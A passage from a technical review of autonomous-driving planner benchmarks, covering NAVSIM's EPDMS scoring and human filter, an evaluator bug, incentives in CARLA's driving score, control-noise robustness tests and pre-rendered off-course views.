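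The time-to-collision check ignores some objects, including those behind the ego vehicle. PDMS could give full marks to the dangerous return described earlier, in which a car moves back into its lane 5 m ahead of a faster one. If the faster car runs into it, the planner is not considered at fault, and if the faster car only just brakes in time, the time-to-collision check does not register the danger.

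NAVSIM v2 extended the score to the EPDMS, whose formula Cao and colleagues give together with its weights:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Each term first passes through a filter that takes the human driver's behaviour into account, which the examples below leave out until the filter's own section. The collision, drivable-area, progress and time-to-collision terms come from PDMS. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define the others:

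- DDC (0, ½ or 1) is a gate with nuPlan's limits of 2 m and 6 m in one second, except that it ignores intersections.
- TLC, traffic light compliance (0 or 1), is a gate that fails if any corner of the car enters an area controlled by a red light.
- LK, lane keeping (0 or 1, weight 2), fails if the car's centre stays more than 0.5 m from the nearest lane centre line for more than 2 s without a break. It also ignores intersections.
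- HC, history comfort (0 or 1, weight 2), joins the planned path to the previous 1.5 s of human driving and applies nuPlan's comfort limits to the whole. A plan that begins with a jolt fails.
- EC, extended comfort (0 or 1, weight 2), compares the plan with the one the planner made a moment earlier. Over the period that both plans cover, they may differ by at most 0.7 m/s² in acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ in jerk, 0.1 rad/s in turning rate and 0.1 rad/s² in turning acceleration. The limits apply to root-mean-square differences, a kind of average that gives large differences extra weight.

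NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* says the lane-keeping term makes an exception for intersections because the centre lines on the map often don't match the markings that the car's sensors pick up there.

| Criterion | CLS | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | gate | gate | gate |
| Drivable area | gate | gate | gate |
| Driving direction | gate | – | gate |
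| Traffic lights | – | – | gate |
| Making progress | gate | – | – |
| Progress | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to collision | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speed limit | 4 | – | – |
| Lane keeping | – | – | 2 |
| Comfort | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Sum of weights | 16 | 12 | 16 |

In a recovery test, the new lane-keeping term in EPDMS acts as a deadline. A car that starts 1 m off centre on an ordinary stretch of road has 2 s to get within 0.5 m of the centre line, whereas Kieto's proposed CARLA test allows 5 s. EPDMS doesn't require the car to stay within that 0.5 m band, so a car that weaves in and out of it every 1.5 s passes the lane-keeping term, although the comfort terms may lower its score.

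The driving-direction limits amount to speed limits, since both refer to a distance covered in one second. A car in the oncoming lane passes below 2 m/s, gets ½ between 2 and 6 m/s, and fails at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) or more. An off-course car on the wrong side of the road can therefore score better on this gate by creeping back than by returning quickly, which is sensible on an empty road but less so when a lorry is approaching.

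### One scene by hand

Suppose an ego vehicle starts 1 m off centre. The planner steers it back to within 0.5 m after 1.5 s without breaking any rule. It covers 80% of the distance that PDM-Closed found to be safe, keeps clear of other cars and starts smoothly, but its plan differs too much from its previous one. All four gates are 1, and the subscores are EP = 0.8, TTC = 1, LK = 1, HC = 1 and EC = 0. The weighted average is

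(5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 13/16 = 0.81

and the EPDMS is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.81 = 0.81.

If one front corner crosses the edge of the road on the way back and nothing else changes, the drivable-area gate becomes 0 and the EPDMS is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 0.81 = 0. If the car hits a traffic cone instead, the collision gate becomes ½ and the score is 0.41. If it also travels 3 m against oncoming traffic within a second, two gates are at ½ and the score is 0.20.

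The drivable-area gate doesn't grade severity, so a car with one corner slightly over the edge and a car in a ditch both score 0. This avoids having to decide how far off the road is as bad as hitting a cone. But a planner that learns to stray less far off the road gets no credit until it stops leaving the road.

EPDMS has no making-progress gate, so a car that stands still can score fairly well. If it stays 1 m off centre when PDM-Closed could have driven on, it gets no points for progress or lane keeping but can get full marks for time to collision and both comfort terms. It then scores 9/16, or 0.56, even though it never recovers.

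A planner can also lead the ranking despite doing badly on a low-weight subscore. In March 2026, PDM-Closed had the highest total on NAVSIM v2's leaderboard of difficult scenes, 56.6, although Cao and colleagues report that it passed extended comfort on only 36% of the recorded views. The total combines a stage on recorded views with a stage on artificial off-course views (see the section on pre-rendered views). Some planners, including the one in *Driving on Registers* (2026), choose their path by predicting the subscores. The section on rewarding the wrong behaviour covers the risks of this practice.

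### The human filter

Automatic rule checks depend on map and object labels, which contain errors. Dauner and colleagues tried to include traffic lights in the original PDMS but left them out because wrong labels in the dataset repeatedly made the human drivers appear to run red lights. On nuPlan's unfiltered training and validation data, the human drivers passed the drivable-area check only 97% of the time. Some of the failures occurred because the software draws the car slightly larger than it is.

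NAVSIM v1 dealt with the problem by dropping every scene in which the human scored below 80. Version 2 filters individual criteria. If m is one of the subscores or gates, the value that enters the formula is

filter(m) = 1, if the human scored 0 on m

filter(m) = the planner's score on m, otherwise

The filter is meant to keep a planner from losing points for something a competent driver also did in the same scene. *SafeDrive* (2026), a paper on another planner for the benchmark, also lists shortcomings of PDMS, including that it penalizes planners for breaking rules the human driver broke too.

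Cao and colleagues give an example of each kind of false alarm. In the first, a truck hides the traffic light for a right turn, and the dataset labels the light red, although the surrounding video frames show it was green. The human turned right, so the filter removes the penalty for any planner that does the same. In the second, the labels are correct, but a car takes a narrow turn close to a stationary vehicle, as drivers commonly do, and its time to collision briefly drops below the limit. The human driver's did too, so the planner keeps its point.

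The filter is crude because it depends only on whether the human scored 0, not on what the human did. If the human clipped the edge of the road by a few centimetres, a planner that drives right off the road in the same scene also gets 1 for the drivable area. If the human ran a red light, every planner can run it without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving is "not always a gold standard for safety". The filter is also stricter about small violations than about large ones. A human who drove 3 m against traffic scores ½, so a planner that does the same loses half its score, but a planner loses nothing in a scene where the human drove 7 m against traffic and scored 0.

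In the artificial off-course scenes, no human ever drove from the position where the planner starts. Cao and colleagues apply the same EPDMS formula to these scenes, but neither they nor their supplement specifies what the filter compares the planner with. There are two plausible readings:

- The filter does nothing because there is no human path. The second stage is then stricter than the first, and a planner that goes through the wrongly labelled green light is excused on the recorded view but scores 0 on the artificial one.
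- The filter uses the human's recorded driving in the original scene. It can then excuse a planner for a mistake that has nothing to do with the human's, because the two cars were in different places.

The choice can't matter much for traffic lights, because the planners on the March 2026 leaderboard passed that gate on roughly 98 to 99% of the artificial views, and false alarms could affect only the rest. It could matter more for lane keeping, where the camera-based planners passed on about 95% of the recorded views but only 45 to 60% of the artificial ones. Starting off course probably explains most of this drop, but nobody can tell how much from the published tables without knowing how the filter works on the artificial views. A clear rule in the benchmark's documentation would settle this.

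### Why papers report both EPDMS and EPDMS*

For several months, NAVSIM's evaluator applied the human filter incorrectly. It changed subscores to 1 where the human had failed, but calculated the total from intermediate values it had not updated. A scene could show a 1 for every criterion and a total of 0. The developers corrected this in September 2025, after many teams had published results.

Papers since then have had to distinguish the two versions. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses EPDMS* for scores from the original evaluator and EPDMS for those from the corrected one. It reports both for two planners on navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set. Applying the formula to the average subscores in the same table gives a rough check on which total fits.

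| Planner | EPDMS* (before the correction) | EPDMS (after) | Formula applied to the average subscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFuture | 86.4 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 87.6 |

The check is only approximate, because the average of many products differs from the product of the averages. Its result is still much closer to the corrected totals, as expected if the old evaluator filtered the subscores but not the total.

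The correction added 3.5 points for one planner and 2.0 for the other, so readers can't convert old scores by adding a constant. It is also large enough to change rankings. DriveFuture's old score of 86.4 is below the corrected 86.8 of DriveWorld-VLA, another planner in the comparison, but its corrected score is three points higher than DriveWorld-VLA's. Hong and colleagues list only an EPDMS* for several older planners, and those scores can be compared fairly only with other EPDMS* results.

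All these navtest figures also come from recorded views alone. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting EPDMS this way because doing so leaves out the off-course views that NAVSIM v2 was built to add. A planner's EPDMS on navtest is therefore very little evidence of how well it recovers, whichever evaluator produced the score.

### The CARLA driving score

The public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator has its own formula, designed for routes that can be several kilometres long. The driving score multiplies the share of the route that the car completes, R, by a penalty for infractions:

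driving score = 100 × R × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

Here n₁ is the number of infractions of the first type and p₁ is the factor applied for each one. In Leaderboard 2.0, the factor is 0.5 for a collision with a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a fixed object. Running a red light has a factor of 0.7, and ignoring a stop sign 0.8. A planner that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Each infraction multiplies the whole score by its factor, but none reduces it to zero by itself. The score has no term for comfort.

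The formula has a serious flaw on long routes. R grows in proportion to the distance, while the penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of infractions. Suppose a planner would have five collisions with vehicles over a full route, spread evenly. After a share R of the route it has had 5R collisions on average, and its score is

100 × R × 0.6^(5R)

A planner that has five vehicle collisions per route scores 100 × 0.6⁵ = 7.8 if it finishes the route. If it stops at 39% of the route, after about two collisions, it scores 14.4, nearly twice as much. A developer could get the higher score by programming the car to park after a fixed distance. For a planner that averages n vehicle collisions per route, the score is highest when the car stops after completing a fraction R = 1 / (n × ln(1/0.6)) of the route, so stopping early raises the score of any planner that averages more than about two.

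This works against recovery in particular. After two planners go off course, one may stay stuck on the verge while the other returns to its lane, drives on and has further collisions. The planner that got stuck can score higher.

Leaderboard 2.1 changes the penalty so that infractions add up in the denominator:

driving score = 100 × R / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

The coefficient for a collision with a vehicle is 0.7. The first collision lowers the score about as much as before, since 1/1.7 is 0.59, but later ones lower it less than they used to. With five evenly spread collisions, a planner that finishes the route scores 100 / (1 + 3.5) = 22.2, and one that stops at 39% scores 16.5. A planner with n evenly spread collisions of this type scores 100 × R / (1 + 0.7nR), which rises with R for any n.

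The normalized driving score keeps the old penalty factors but replaces the number of infractions with the number per unit of distance driven. If infractions are evenly spread along the route, this rate is the same wherever the car stops, so the score rises in proportion to route completion, R. With the kilometre as the unit, five collisions on a 10 km route give a rate of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.6^0.5, or 0.77. Finishing the route then scores 77, and stopping at 39% with the same collision rate scores 30.

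| Score, with five evenly spread vehicle collisions | Stop at 39% | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Original driving score | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 16.5 | 22.2 |
| Normalized, 10 km route, per kilometre | 30 | 77 |

A score of 77 looks generous for a planner that hit five cars. It is that high because of the choice of unit, and counting collisions per 10 km would bring the finishing score back down to 7.8. The normalized score is therefore better for comparing planners than for judging whether any of them drives acceptably.

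Neither reply works if the infractions are clustered. Suppose a planner drives the first 90% of a route perfectly and reaches a junction where it will hit two cars. Stopping before the junction scores 90 under both new formulas. Finishing the route scores 42 under Leaderboard 2.1 and 90 under the normalized version with a 10 km route. A real driver who expected to hit two cars should also stop, so the incentive is partly reasonable, but a planner could exploit it to avoid every hard junction. Reporting the share of routes completed separately would expose this behavior. The HD-Score of the HUGSIM simulator, which the section on full closed-loop simulation covers, also multiplies by route completion.

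### Alternatives to a single average

CLS, PDMS and EPDMS all average over scenes, so very different planners can also get the same score. Suppose two planners each drive 16 scenes under EPDMS. One gets too close to another car in every scene but does everything else perfectly, so it scores 11/16 each time. The other drives 11 scenes perfectly and has a serious collision in each of the other five. Both average 0.69. An engineer would treat them very differently, since the first may need only a larger safety margin while the second crashes in nearly a third of its scenes.

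nuPlan-R, a variant of nuPlan with more realistic traffic, reports two further figures beside the usual average. The success rate is the share of scenes that the planner gets through without a critical failure, and the all-core pass rate is the share in which it satisfies all the core criteria at once. In the example, if time to collision counts as a core criterion, the planner that always drives too close has a success rate of 100% and an all-core pass rate of 0%. The planner that sometimes crashes has 69% on both. The two rates together show a difference that the average hides, and they don't depend on anyone's choice of weights. Their drawback is that a pass requires a threshold, so a planner that misses one criterion by a hair counts the same as one that misses several by a long way.

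The results also depend on the simulated traffic. In nuPlan's reactive mode, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the distance to the car in front. These cars keep to the middle of their lanes and behave very predictably. nuPlan-R replaces them with a learned model of human drivers. In this traffic, existing learned planners performed better relative to rule-based ones than they had in IDM traffic. The nuPlan-R paper concludes that simple traffic models overstate the performance of rule-based planners and hide some of the strengths of learned ones in complex interactions.

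Karnchanachari and colleagues had already warned that their rule-based planner may have an unfair advantage, because it uses IDM and so shares its assumptions with the IDM traffic around it. Its score rose from 0.73 with replayed traffic to 0.76 with IDM traffic, while the score of UrbanDriver, a learned planner, fell from 0.68 to 0.67. These changes are small, and traffic that can brake for the ego vehicle should help most planners, so the scores are only weak evidence of an unfair advantage. The comparison in nuPlan-R is better evidence because it changes the traffic model itself, but a learned traffic model may also give an advantage to planners trained on similar data.

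KE:SAI, whose example of the swerving plan showed the trouble with displacement errors, proposes a different kind of summary in *Making Progress Measurable*. It would use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In a common version, the probability that planner i passes scene j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

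where θ is the planner's ability, b is the scene's difficulty and a is how sharply the scene separates strong planners from weak ones. If a = 1, a planner whose ability is one unit above a scene's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below passes 27% of the time. A computer finds the values that best fit the results of many planners on many scenes.

An average gives every scene the same weight, even one that almost every planner passes. Dauner and colleagues found that driving straight ahead at constant speed earned a PDMS of 78.7 on nuPlan's unfiltered data, so most of those scenes hardly test a planner. NAVSIM removes scenes where this trivial planner scores above 80. Item response theory doesn't need such a cut-off, because an easy scene has little influence on a strong planner's ability estimate. If two scenes have the same discrimination (a), one that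 a planner passes 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information about its ability as one it passes half the time. Starts from which no planner can recover also carry almost no weight.

The method can compare planners that drove different sets of scenes, provided that the sets overlap or other planners link them. That would help with tests such as Gao and colleagues' turns, which can leave each planner with a different set. The method can also flag scenes that may contain errors. If strong planners fail a scene as often as weak ones, its value of a is close to zero, perhaps because a traffic light is wrongly labelled. Engineers could then correct the label, which is better than using the human filter to excuse every planner.

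The basic model assigns each planner a single ability, θ, but a planner may handle junctions well and recover badly, and one value would blur the two. Testers could estimate recovery ability separately, but they would need enough off-course scenes and planners to do so reliably. The model also treats scenes as independent given a planner's ability, although a dozen artificial views of the same street are likely to produce related failures. Finally, θ only compares planners on a given set of scenes, so a regulator or manufacturer would still need the number of runs that ended in a collision.

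## Disturbing the controls while the planner drives

A tester can also push the car off course during a drive by adding errors to its acceleration and steering. The car then reaches the off-course state through its own motion, so planners that read past frames get its actual history instead of the invented one that an offset start can give them. Canevaro and colleagues run this test in the nuPlan simulator as one of the two tracks of Shift & Drift, published in July 2026. The other track moves planners to unfamiliar cities, and further runs combine the two.

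Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe how nuPlan normally turns a plan into movement. The planner outputs an eight-second path, and a tracking controller called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) converts it into an acceleration and a steering rate (how fast the front wheels' steering angle changes). A simple model of the car applies both commands for one time step, then the planner receives the car's new state. Canevaro and colleagues add noise to both commands, so the car never moves exactly as the controller commanded.

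Small steering errors matter because their effects accumulate. An error in the steering rate leaves the wheels at the wrong angle. This keeps changing the car's heading, which moves the car sideways. A car with 3 m between its axles, travelling at 10 m/s with its wheels 1 degree too far to the right, turns by about 3.3 degrees per second. If nothing corrects the error, the car is 0.29 m off its path after 1 s and 1.2 m off after 2 s, enough to put a car of ordinary width over the edge of a 3.5 m lane.

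### Two kinds of noise

Let nₖ be the noise added to one of the commands at step k, and let εₖ be a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Independent Gaussian noise is

nₖ = σεₖ

where σ sets the strength. Each step's error has nothing to do with the one before, so the command jitters. The other model is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, whose errors persist:

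nₖ₊₁ = nₖ + θ(μ − nₖ)Δt + σ√Δt εₖ

Here Δt is the length of a step, μ is the value the noise tends to return to (0 if the noise is unbiased), and θ is how strongly it returns. Canevaro and colleagues set θ to 2 per second. With steps of 0.1 s, each value keeps 80% of the previous one and adds new random noise scaled by 0.32σ. An error to the left therefore tends to stay to the left, and about half of it remains after 0.3 s. A gust of crosswind or slack in the steering would act more like this than like noise drawn independently at each step.

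Both kinds come in three levels (low, medium and high), with the same σ for both kinds at each level.

### Results on familiar streets

Canevaro and colleagues tested five planners on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 scenes from nuPlan's validation data. One was PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner described earlier. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, and PLUTO also uses rules to choose among its learned paths. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained the fifth planner by reinforcement learning. It drove in simulation and adjusted its behaviour to increase the rewards it received for good driving.

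The table gives each planner's CLS, scaled to 100, in traffic that replays the recorded cars. The noisy results are means over three random seeds, and the last column includes the standard deviation across seeds.

| Planner | No noise | Independent: low | Medium | High | Correlated: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 93.31 | 92.23 | 88.40 | 93.19 | 92.39 | 87.08 ± 4.89 |
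| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 90.92 | 87.21 | 76.46 | 88.49 | 80.05 | 70.45 ± 3.54 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 90.39 | 79.77 | 67.87 | 87.76 | 72.08 | 63.39 ± 2.65 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 87.22 | 77.52 | 63.40 | 84.31 | 68.03 | 52.90 ± 7.52 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 83.02 | 68.83 | 51.97 | 79.29 | 54.46 | 42.69 ± 0.99 |

Without noise, the top three planners are about one point apart. Under the strongest correlated noise, CaRL is nearly 17 points ahead of PDM-Closed and more than 44 ahead of PlanTF. The order at that noise level is the same with reactive traffic, where CaRL scores 85.76 and PlanTF scores 38.70. The imitation planners do badly even though their training included artificially displaced examples meant to teach recovery. Canevaro and colleagues plot one case in which Diffusion Planner drifts from the lane centre over several seconds and crosses into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stays centred.

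CaRL's lead is large compared with the spread between seeds. The order of PLUTO and Diffusion Planner is less certain because they are 10.5 points apart and Diffusion Planner's results have a standard deviation of 7.5.

That spread is larger than independent disturbances should produce. A score between 0 and 100 can have a standard deviation of at most 50 across repeated runs of a scene. If every scene had its own independent disturbances, the average over 1,118 scenes should have a standard deviation between seeds of at most 50/√1118, or about 1.5 points. Perhaps all the scenes under one seed received the same sequence of disturbances, or the noisy runs used far fewer scenes. If the scenes shared a sequence, the results cover only three patterns of disturbance, and adding seeds would improve their reliability more than adding scenes would.

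### The same σ is not the same disturbance

PlanTF and Diffusion Planner lose about 10 points more under the strongest correlated noise than under the strongest independent noise. Canevaro and colleagues attribute this to a failure to recover from errors that last for several frames. They may be right, but the correlated noise also pushes the car further.

Suppose nothing corrects the steering. After N steps, the error in the wheel angle is Δt times the sum of the errors in the steering rate. With independent noise, this total has a standard deviation of

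σΔt√N

With correlated noise, each random draw adds σ√Δt at first, then 80% of that at the next step, then 64%, and so on. Its total contribution is σ√Δt × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), which is 0.316σ × 5, or 1.58σ. Over many steps, the standard deviation of the wheel-angle error is therefore about

1.58σΔt√N

The ratio between the two is 1/(θ√Δt), so it falls as the step gets longer, from 2.2 at 0.05 s per step to 1 at 0.25 s, where the two kinds of noise build up equally. The nuPlan (2023) documentation specifies 10 steps per second for up to 15 s, which confirms the 0.1 s step and the ratio of about 1.6. If the correlated noise starts at zero, the ratio rises toward that value only gradually, from 1.07 after 1 s to 1.55 after 15 s.

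A fairer comparison would make σ about 1.6 times larger for the independent noise. If the imitation planners still did worse under correlated noise, the likely reason would be that its errors persist. If the difference disappeared, the planners would have done worse under correlated noise only because it was a larger disturbance. This matching is only approximate for a car under control, because planners and tracking controllers correct slow errors more easily than fast ones.

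Independent noise also changes more from one step to the next, by about 1.41σ, compared with 0.33σ for correlated noise. This makes its jolts about four times as large, which affects the comfort subscore.

### What a drop in CLS hides

Comfort makes up 2/16 of the weighted average in the CLS and is scored all or nothing, so a planner loses all 12.5 points for one brief violation in a 15-second scene. Noise can directly cause such a violation even if the planner keeps the car in its lane.

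If the noise on acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², independent noise produces jerk with a standard deviation of 4.2 m/s³, before any smoothing by the simulator. nuPlan limits jerk along the direction of travel to 4.13 m/s³, so about a third of all steps would exceed the limit and almost every scene would fail. Correlated noise with the same standard deviation produces jerk of only about 1 m/s³ and would rarely exceed the limit by itself.

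The 12.5-point maximum makes it possible to work out how much of each drop must have another cause.

| Planner | Drop under the strongest correlated noise | Smallest part that comfort cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 6.8 | 0 |
| PDM-Closed | 22.4 | 9.9 |
| PLUTO | 29.5 | 17.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| PlanTF | 41.6 | 29.1 |

Discomfort could account for CaRL's entire drop if 54% of its scenes newly failed the comfort check and nothing else changed. The other four planners must have lost points for other reasons too, and for each of them the part that discomfort can't explain is larger than CaRL's whole drop. CaRL's advantage over the three imitation planners therefore comes from more than a smoother ride. For PDM-Closed the margin is only about 3 points, which is within the spread between seeds.

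Some of the remaining losses also have causes other than failure to recover. Noise on acceleration makes the car's speed vary, so it can exceed the speed limit or get too close to the car in front without leaving its lane. A planner fails nuPlan's time-to-collision check if the predicted time falls to 0.95 s or below at any moment. A planner might also respond to the noise by slowing down, which reduces its progress.

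Canevaro and colleagues give only the total CLS for the noisy runs. Separate pass rates for the drivable-area, driving-direction and at-fault collision gates, with and without noise, would show how often a disturbance led to a serious failure. They could also calculate the CLS without its comfort term and report comfort separately. Replaying the human driver's path under the same noise, with a good tracking controller, would show roughly how much the noise lowers the score when the planned path is good.

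nuPlan already records how far the car is from the human driver's position at each moment, though this doesn't affect the score. One version adds the difference in heading, counting a radian as 2.5 m, so 5 degrees adds 0.22 m. These measures are poor substitutes for recovery because, like ADE, they treat a car that has fallen behind the human as if it had drifted sideways. It would be better to record the distance from the lane centre and the heading error relative to the lane. The tester could then apply the same noise with no corrections and calculate what share of the resulting deviation the planner removed.

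Even these measurements would mostly show how well a planner holds its course, because the noise never stops. To test recovery, the tester could disturb the controls for 2 s, stop, and time how long the car takes to return to its course and stay there. The criteria proposed for offset starts would also work here, and this test has the advantage that the car's recent motion would be real. A planner that resists the disturbance well would start its return from a smaller deviation, so the tester should report the largest deviation along with the time.

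### Why CaRL may do so well

Canevaro and colleagues probably tested the version of CaRL that Jaeger and colleagues tuned specifically for nuPlan, because the noise-free scores they report (93.87 in replayed traffic and 93.12 in reactive traffic) are identical to that version's. Its reward adds up progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2, with the same weights and comfort limits as the CLS. Colliding or leaving the drivable area ends the training run, so the planner can earn no further reward.

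The tuned version passes the comfort check in 97% of noise-free scenes, against 89% for the standard version, which scores 91.25 overall. The tuned version's advantage under noise may come partly from having learned to protect what the test measures. But a close match to the score can't fully explain the advantage, because PDM-Closed scores its simulated paths with a near copy of the CLS, as Dauner and colleagues describe, and still loses 22 points. Its simulation assumes the car will carry out the commands without noise.

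Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL learned to recover during training. Reinforcement learners explore by randomly varying their preferred actions. Throughout training, CaRL sampled its acceleration and steering from a distribution and had to keep driving from wherever the car ended up. The tuned version did this for a billion steps. Small control errors and their consequences are therefore not very off-distribution for CaRL, whereas an imitation planner is trained only on human driving and any displaced examples its developers add. This is an advantage when controls are imprecise, but it doesn't show that CaRL would recover equally well from positions it rarely reached while exploring.

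CaRL also controls the car differently. The other planners output a path, which nuPlan's tracking controller follows. CaRL outputs an acceleration and a target wheel angle, and its software converts the target into a steering rate. If that conversion starts from the car's actual wheel angle, each command cancels the steering error left by the previous step, so independent errors can't build up in the wheel angle. The tracking controller also corrects errors, but it may do so less effectively. Jaeger and colleagues found that, even without noise, a replay of the human's path scored 93.5 with the standard tracker and 96.2 with a more accurate one. Running the imitation planners under noise with the more accurate tracker would show how much of their loss comes from the standard one.

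Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated the contributions of reward design, closed-loop training and the flexibility of the learned planner. A simple first step would be to run the standard version of CaRL under the same noise. It also learned through exploration and uses the same controls, but its reward follows the CLS less closely. A similar drop would suggest that the tuned reward isn't what makes CaRL robust. A much larger drop would suggest that the reward matters, or that the tuned version benefited from training on twice as many samples.

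### Noise in unfamiliar cities

For the other track, Canevaro and colleagues converted traffic recorded from the air into 1,182 nuPlan scenes, a set they call DeepPlan. The scenes come from Sindelfingen, Munich, Stuttgart, Berlin and San Francisco. The planners drove there without further training. These are the results in replayed traffic without noise:

| Planner | CLS | Making-progress gate passed | No at-fault collision |
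|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 72.57 | 91% | 89% |
| PDM-Closed | 48.07 | 67% | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner | 37.49 | 63% | 79% |
| PLUTO | 36.74 | 53% | 89% |
| PlanTF | 34.00 | 52% | 86% |

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that in new cities, imitation planners tend to fail dangerously and rule-based planners tend to fail conservatively. Diffusion Planner fits this description, but PLUTO avoids at-fault collisions about as often as CaRL does, and its low score comes mainly from scenes in which it covers less than a fifth of the distance the human drove. Much of CaRL's lead comes from the fact that it keeps moving. In reactive traffic, PLUTO's score rises to 63.03, and CaRL's lead over the next-best planner shrinks from 24.5 points to 7.2.

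Canevaro and colleagues then added the control noise in these cities. They conclude that the two difficulties compound each other, and that CaRL's advantage is even clearer when both are present. The losses under the strongest correlated noise do not support the first of these conclusions:

| Planner | Loss on Val14 | Loss on DeepPlan |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 6.8 points (7%) | 3.9 points (5%) |
| PDM-Closed | 22.4 points (24%) | 7.1 points (15%) |
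| PLUTO | 29.5 points (32%) | 7.0 points (19%) |
| Diffusion Planner | 37.0 points (41%) | 7.5 points (20%) |
| PlanTF | 41.6 points (49%) | 10.9 points (32%) |

Noise lowers every planner's score less on DeepPlan than on Val14, both in points and as a share of the noise-free score, which is the opposite of what we would expect if noise did more harm in unfamiliar cities. With noise, CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed is wider on DeepPlan (27.7 points) than on Val14 (16.6), but its lead on DeepPlan was already 24.5 points without noise.

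Noise could be just as dangerous in the new cities despite the smaller losses, because a scene that already scores 0 can't score any lower. PLUTO fails the making-progress gate in nearly half the DeepPlan scenes, so noise can lower its score only in the others. If those are mostly simple scenes, the planner may also have more room to correct its errors.

The scoring limits also differ. Under nuPlan's usual limits, the human drivers scored only about 65 on DeepPlan, largely because the checks flagged safe manoeuvres. Canevaro and colleagues therefore relaxed several limits. A car may extend 3 m beyond the drivable area instead of 0.3 m, and the minimum time to collision is 0.5 s instead of about 1 s. The limits on braking, driving against traffic and jerk along the direction of travel are also looser. The looser limits are reasonable for streets where people regularly drive around obstacles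 and pedestrians, but they make the score less sensitive to drift. A car that ends up with one corner 2 m off the road scores 0 on Val14 but can still get full marks on DeepPlan.

To test whether the two difficulties compound, an evaluator could take only the scenes a planner completes safely without noise, apply the same limits in both sets, and compare how many it still completes with noise. Matching the scenes for speed and lane width would also help, because the same steering error takes a fast car out of a narrow lane much sooner than a slow car out of a wide one.

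## Testing recovery from pre-rendered off-course views

When control noise pushes a car off course in nuPlan, the simulator only has to update a few coordinates, because the planners there don't use cameras. A camera-based planner needs new images for every position the car reaches, and a closed-loop simulator renders them during the drive. Pseudo-simulation, the two-stage test in NAVSIM v2, instead uses pre-rendered off-course images. Cao and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and revised their paper in 2026.

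In Stage 1, the planner makes a plan from a recorded view. In Stage 2, it makes a new plan from each of several artificial views of what the cameras would see from places the car might have reached four seconds later. Views from the places nearest to where the first plan ends count most towards the score. All the images exist before the test begins, so the test can run in parallel, like an open-loop test.

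### Choosing the off-course starts

In Stage 1, a simulated car follows the planner's four-second path to its end, and the planner cannot revise it. Other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they can brake for the simulated car, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. The run produces an EPDMS and an endpoint, the car's final position.

Cao and colleagues choose the Stage 2 starts without knowing this endpoint. They take the position that the human driver reached after the same four seconds and lay a grid of possible starts around it:

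- Across the road, there is a point every 0.5 m, up to 2 m on each side.
- Along the road, there is a point every 5 m, from the shortest distance in which the car could have stopped to the longest it could have covered, if it brakes or accelerates at no more than 4 m/s².

A car travelling at 10 m/s could stop in 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m by braking at 4 m/s², or cover 10 × 4 + ½ × 4 × 4² = 72 m in 4 s at a full acceleration of 4 m/s². Its grid has about 12 rows of nine points, or more than 100 points. Far fewer of these become usable starts, up to about 20 in fast scenes.

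Each start also needs a heading and a recent motion history, because planners take these as inputs. Cao and colleagues search a set of human driving data for the path that best fits the start, and use its heading and motion. They reject a path if its speed differs from the original driver's by more than 1 m/s, its acceleration by more than 1 m/s² or its heading by more than 20 degrees. They then remove every start that already breaks one of the four gated rules (collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights), and drop any scene with fewer than five starts left.

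The test starts four seconds after the recorded moment instead of displacing the car at that moment. The delay gives surrounding traffic time to react to the ego vehicle's new position. It also gives the car a believable history leading up to the start, which avoids the frozen history in Kieto's proposed CARLA test. But the history still comes from a human driver. A planner that weaves would reach the start while weaving, which may be harder to recover from.

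The matching rule's 1 m/s limit on speed differences causes another mismatch. Suppose the human keeps a constant speed while the planner brakes evenly at 2.5 m/s², ending up 20 m behind and 10 m/s slower. If the limit applies to every start, as the paper's wording implies, the car at the nearest start is still going almost as fast as the human, so the test puts the planner in the right place but going much too fast.

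### Rendering the views

The images come from 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in space. Software adjusts each blob's position, shape, colour and transparency until pictures drawn from the blobs match the recorded photographs. It can then draw the scene from places where there was no camera. Moving vehicles have their own sets of blobs, so the software can move them separately from the street.

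Cao and colleagues adapted a method that normally combines several drives past the same place. They use a single drive, because only part of their dataset includes repeat visits. They leave out recordings with water droplets or lens flare, and they discard reconstructions that look poor. Processing a scene takes one to two hours but is done only once, because every planner can use the same images.

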